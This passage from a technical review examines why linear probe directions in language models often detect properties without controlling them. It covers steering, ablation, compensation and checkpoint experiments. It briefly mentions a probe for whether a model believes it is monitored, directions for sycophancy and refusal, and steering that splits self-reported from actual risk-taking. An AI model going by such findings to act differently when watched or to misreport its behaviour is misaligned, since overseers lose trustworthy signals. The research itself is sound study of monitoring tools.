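| 6.9B | −1.88 (step 1,000) | 0.80 (step 8,000) | 0.45 |
| 12B | −2.43 (step 2,000) | 2.49 (step 8,000) | −0.56 |

The push had no more effect than random pushes in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. The five exceptions were four negative values in the first 2,000 steps and the 12B model's positive value at step 8,000. Chance alone would produce about two exceptions, so five is weak evidence of an effect. But all twelve values at the first two checkpoints are negative, which suggests that pushes at those checkpoints slightly reduced the score of the designated answer.

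Xun describes the pattern as a lag, with information becoming readable before it becomes causal. In these data it never becomes causal, since no model shows an effect at the last checkpoint. Probes were also near their maximum at the first checkpoint, so the data could not have shown a causal effect appearing before the information was readable.

The null result concerns one direction at one place in the network and does not show that the models ignore the target variable. By the end of training, the 2.8B model's own answer score had an AUROC of 0.968, so its output depended on whatever distinguishes the two kinds of prompt.

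The result also depends on the size of the push. In the 12B model, the typical size of the activation's component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training. A push of length one was therefore about 26 times the typical component at the start of training and less than half of it at the end. Xun also tried other strengths and found no effect in the null cells.

Small effects would have been hard to detect in any case. The largest effect in the study was 0.016, while a typical random push changed the answer score by about 0.029 in the 6.9B model and 0.033 in the 12B model. Xun treats effects below this noise floor as unresolved, so every result for these two models is unresolved, including the 12B model's positive value at step 8,000.

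Xun concludes that later layers use the component less and less, because the effect of the push divided by the component's size was at most 0.11 percent at the end of training. But this ratio shrinks whenever the component grows, even if the model's response to a given push stays the same. If the response is linear, the component's influence is the effect of a unit push *multiplied* by the component's size.

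Xun repeated the experiment on two sizes of OLMo-2, another family of models with public checkpoints. The pattern was the same but less pronounced. Xun had decided in advance to rate any replication with fewer than three sizes as "weak" at most.

### Is the probe reading the prompt?

At step 1,000, a Pythia model has completed less than 1 percent of its training and answers these tasks roughly at chance. A probe that is nearly perfect at that point may be detecting something simple, such as the wording or layout of the prompt. Even a network with random weights preserves much of the information in its input, as Hewitt and Liang's probe for part of speech showed. If Xun's probes detect the prompt template, there is little reason to expect that steering the model along their directions would change its answer.

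Xun's checkpoints do not include an untrained network. Training a probe on such a network would show how much of the signal comes from the input alone. Another test is to train the probe on one phrasing and apply it to others. *Causal Tongue-Tie* did this with five phrasings of the same questions about cause and effect. Probes trained on one phrasing were 96 to 100 percent accurate on that phrasing but averaged 67.2 percent on the others, with some at chance.

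The forum post *Probing is not enough* describes an example from AI safety, a probe trained to detect whether a model believes that someone is monitoring it. The probe was highly accurate, but it was tracking the text of the prompt.

### Detecting, steering and silencing

Xun added the probe's direction but never removed it, and adding and removing a direction can give opposite results. Suppose a model answers "yes" when a coordinate is positive and "no" when it is negative, and the coordinate is always 2 or −2. Adding 1 gives 3 or −1, so no answer changes. Deleting the coordinate sets it to 0 in both cases, so the model can no longer tell them apart. Conversely, as an earlier example showed, adding to a coordinate can change the output even when deleting that coordinate does nothing.

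*A necessity check for linear safety probes*, a 2026 LessWrong post, tests three uses of a direction separately. A direction *detects* a behaviour if it distinguishes activations with the behaviour from those without it. It *steers* the behaviour if pushing activations harder along the direction changes the behaviour's frequency more. It *silences* the behaviour if projecting the direction out of the residual stream makes the behaviour less frequent.

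One of the behaviours was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The post tested two directions for it at layer 12 of Llama-3, one computed from the difference between class averages and the other fitted by logistic regression. Both detected sycophancy with an AUROC of at least 0.91 on new data, and both steered it. Removing the difference-of-averages direction reduced sycophancy, but removing the logistic regression direction had no detectable effect. In the post's tests on refusal, too, removing a direction that detected the behaviour well did not always change the behaviour.

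Logistic regression finds the direction that classifies best. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that this direction can separate the classes better than the difference between their averages. But removing this direction may leave much of the property behind. Take the activation (z + n, n) from the discussion of LEACE, where z is the property and n is unrelated noise, and suppose the model reads the first coordinate. If n can take any value, only the direction (1, −1) separates the classes perfectly, because it cancels the noise.

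| Direction removed | Activation after removal | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| None | (z + n, n) | z + n |
| (1, −1), the best classifier | (z/2 + n, z/2 + n) | z/2 + n |
| (1, 0), the difference between averages | (0, n) | 0 |

Removing the best classifier's direction leaves half of the signal. If z is 1 or −1 and the noise n has a standard deviation of 0.2, the sign of z/2 + n still matches z more than 99 percent of the time. The same thing may have happened with sycophancy, though the post does not test this explanation.

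Removing a mixture of an unread and a dormant direction can also change the output, so silencing does not prove causal control, although the post calls it the only one of the three tests that does. The post's procedure also tests only whether the change in the behaviour's frequency differs from zero, without a comparison against random directions.

### Matching the intervention to the question

*Causal Tongue-Tie* found that removing a direction had an effect but pushing along it did not. Its main questions came with stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In Qwen and Mistral models with up to 72 billion parameters, a probe recovered the answer the story supports at least 96.9 percent of the time, but the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35.0 to 52.5 percent of the time.

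The experimenters then edited Qwen2.5-7B at layer 27, near the end of the network, by removing a direction that separates questions of the form "does A cause B?" from their reversals. On 30 pairs that agree with common sense, this reduced the difference between the model's outputs for the two questions by 96.3 percent. Removing a similar direction fitted to nonsense questions reduced it by 31.7 percent, and removing a random direction had almost no effect.

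For the contradictory stories, moving the coordinate along this direction to values typical of ordinary stories changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points. With 80 questions, the experiment could not reliably detect changes below about 10 points.

Removal has a large effect partly because of how the direction was chosen. The two activations in a pair differ most along it, so removing it makes them more alike. Late in the network, this should make the outputs more alike too, even if the direction does not carry the correct answer. The push also had little to change, because the average coordinates for ordinary and contradictory stories differed by only about half a standard deviation.

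Replacing the whole activation with one from an ordinary story corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers (57.1 percent), well above the controls. But random guessing would also correct about half of them, so this is modest evidence that the activation carries the right answer.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied how Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English, responds to false premises. One type of prompt hides the falsehood in a question about something else, such as "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" They selected 25 prompts on which the model accepted the falsehood even though the true word could be read from its activations. They projected out different directions at layers 19 to 29 while the model wrote its answer.

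| Direction removed | Answers corrected | Answers changed in any way |
|---|---|---|
| That of the false word | 11 of 25 | 22 |
| Random | 0 | 7 |
| That of the true word | 0 | 12 |
| A probe for true and false premises | 0 | 3 |

Davide and Collovà conclude that the probe captures a real representation that plays no causal role in the falsehood. But they removed the probe's direction in layers where the probe was only about 61 percent accurate, below its peak of 77 percent at layer 10.

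The test also looked for the wrong effect. A probe for false premises detects information that should help a model resist them, so if the model used that information, removing it should make the model accept more falsehoods, not fewer. The informative test would be to remove the probe's direction on prompts that the model answers correctly and count the new errors. Davide and Collovà ran that test for the directions of the true words. The true answer disappeared on 99 of 116 prompts, compared with 3 for random directions.

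Whether an edit has an effect also depends on which output the experimenter measures. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four models with seven to eight billion parameters each. They measured how much risk the models took in two gambling games and how much risk-taking the models reported on two questionnaires. They scaled each edit to the normal variation along its direction, so its relative size did not change as it did in Xun's experiment.

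The table gives the median effect divided by the standard deviation of the effects of random directions. The researchers counted an effect only if this ratio was above 3.5.

| Source of the direction | Risk taken in games | Self-reported risk-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the game | 6.2 | 33.4 and 6.9 (one figure per questionnaire) |
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
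| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering with descriptions of risk-taking people showed a clear effect on the questionnaires but none in the games, so an experimenter's conclusion would depend on which of the two they measured. By combining directions, Kocielnik and colleagues could make a model report more risk-taking while it took less risk, or the reverse, in 69 to 89 percent of attempts, depending on the model.

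The directions that changed behaviour do not seem to represent a general willingness to take risks. Directions derived from the model's own choices kept only 7 percent of their effect in the other game. Directions derived from instructions kept 32 percent of their effect on behaviour after the researchers removed superficial cues, such as a preference for larger numbers.

### Other copies of the information

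Removing one direction may leave behaviour unchanged because the model also encodes the same information in other directions. The basic check is to train a new probe on the edited activations and see whether it still succeeds. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that incomplete removal can still change behaviour. Removing a single probe direction affected behaviour more than removing any of 200 control directions, although the target could still be decoded from the activations.

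If copies remain, the experimenter has to remove them together, because each can look dispensable when tested alone. Kocielnik and colleagues saw a similar effect within their steering directions. They took the directions based on descriptions of risk-taking people and removed the components shared with one other source of self-report directions. On average, 72 percent of the effect on self-report remained. When they removed the components shared with all the other sources at once, 7 percent remained.

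That experiment edited the vector the researchers added, not the model's own activations. To test for copies in the model itself, researchers could erase the property at every layer and token, as in concept scrubbing, or keep only the chosen directions and check whether they are enough.

### Later components that compensate

A model can also make up for a deletion after it happens, as BERT did when it rebuilt part of speech. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured such compensation in a 7B model from Google DeepMind. The prompts asked for facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and compared two quantities:

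- The *direct effect* is the change in the answer's score when every later component keeps its original output.
- The *total effect* is the change when later components can respond to the edit.

If a layer directly contributes 2 points to an answer's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.6, later components have made up 1.4 points, or 70 percent. McGrath and colleagues found about this proportion in the middle layers. After the removal, some later attention layers contributed more to the answer, and some late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less.

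*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that when a single attention head is removed, the rest of the model partly compensates. This happened on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes, and the amount varied greatly from token to token. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 percent of the compensation to the final normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the activation vector, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains. For example, suppose an answer scores 10 and a head supplies 0.5 of that. Removing the head leaves 9.5, but if normalisation then scales everything up by 2 percent, the final score is 9.69, and the head appears to have supplied only 0.31.

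An experimenter can test whether compensation explains a null result by repeating the deletion while holding later components at their original outputs. If an effect appears only then, compensation had hidden it. McGrath and colleagues use a small model to illustrate two ways this can happen. In the model, one component writes x, which normally equals the input u, and a later component adds f, so the output is x + f.

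| | Normal output | Output after setting x to 0 | Output after setting x to another value v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: f = −x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup: f = 0 if x = u, otherwise f = u | u | u | v + u |

Deleting x doesn't change the output when x is erased or when it has a backup. With erasure, the null result is correct because x never influences the output. But if there is a backup, x normally supplies the whole answer, and deleting it doesn't show this. Replacing x with a different value distinguishes the two cases.

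Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent backups are mostly counterweights, components that always oppose a signal and stop when the signal disappears. Compensation is often partial, and the distinction then affects how to interpret a small effect from deleting a component. Suppose a component adds 1 to a score and counterweights always subtract 0.7 in response. The component's net contribution in normal operation is 0.3, and deletion measures this correctly. If a backup instead supplies 0.7 only after the deletion, the component's normal contribution is 1, but deletion lowers the score by only 0.3 and so understates it.

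Ahmad and colleagues tested their claim on paired true and false statements in four models. In each, they found one or two neurons that account for slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. They changed these neurons' values in steps, from their normal values for one statement to their values for its partner. A backup should stay inactive at first and then switch on, whereas a counterweight should change in proportion to the edit.

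Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 responded to the signal reliably and almost linearly. Of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. The researchers selected directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. The results do not show whether counterweights explain the irregular compensation that Rushing and Nanda saw on ordinary text.

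Editing in steps also avoids a problem with setting a neuron to zero. If a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and −1 on its false partner, the neutral value is 1. Setting it to zero moves the true statement three quarters of the way to its partner's value, but the false statement only a quarter of the way.

### The wrong place or the wrong direction

A model may not use a property at the place where a probe reads it best. For example, deleting grammatical number in BERT's early layers caused many errors when done at the noun but few when done at the blank. Experimenters can therefore repeat the edit across layers and tokens. They can also replace the whole activation at each place with one from an input that has a different value of the property. If the answer does not change, the model probably gets the information from somewhere else, and a null result for one direction at that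 place is only weak evidence about whether the model uses the property.

If patching the whole activation does change the answer, the direction may be wrong, possibly because of an error in converting units. Researchers often rescale each activation entry to a standard deviation of one before they train a probe. *Refit the Probe* points out that they must then divide each of the probe's weights by the entry's original standard deviation. If two entries have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a probe with weights (1, 1) on the rescaled entries reads the direction (1, 0.1) in the model, so deleting (1, 1) would remove a different direction.

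The direction that reads a property best can also differ from the one the model uses to represent it. *The best vector for probing is not the best vector for steering*, another forum post, considers activations that are sums of overlapping feature directions. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The probe (1, −0.75) reads only the first feature, because its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is zero. But adding (1, −0.75) to the activation raises the first feature by 1.56 and lowers the second by 0.94. If the answer depends on both features, these changes can partly cancel, and adding the vector may seem to have no effect.

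An experimenter can rule out a poor estimate by fitting the direction on separate halves of the data and checking that the results agree. They can also repeat the test with the difference between class averages and with LEACE, checking on new data that a newly trained probe can no longer detect the property. In the sycophancy experiment, a second estimate overturned the null result.
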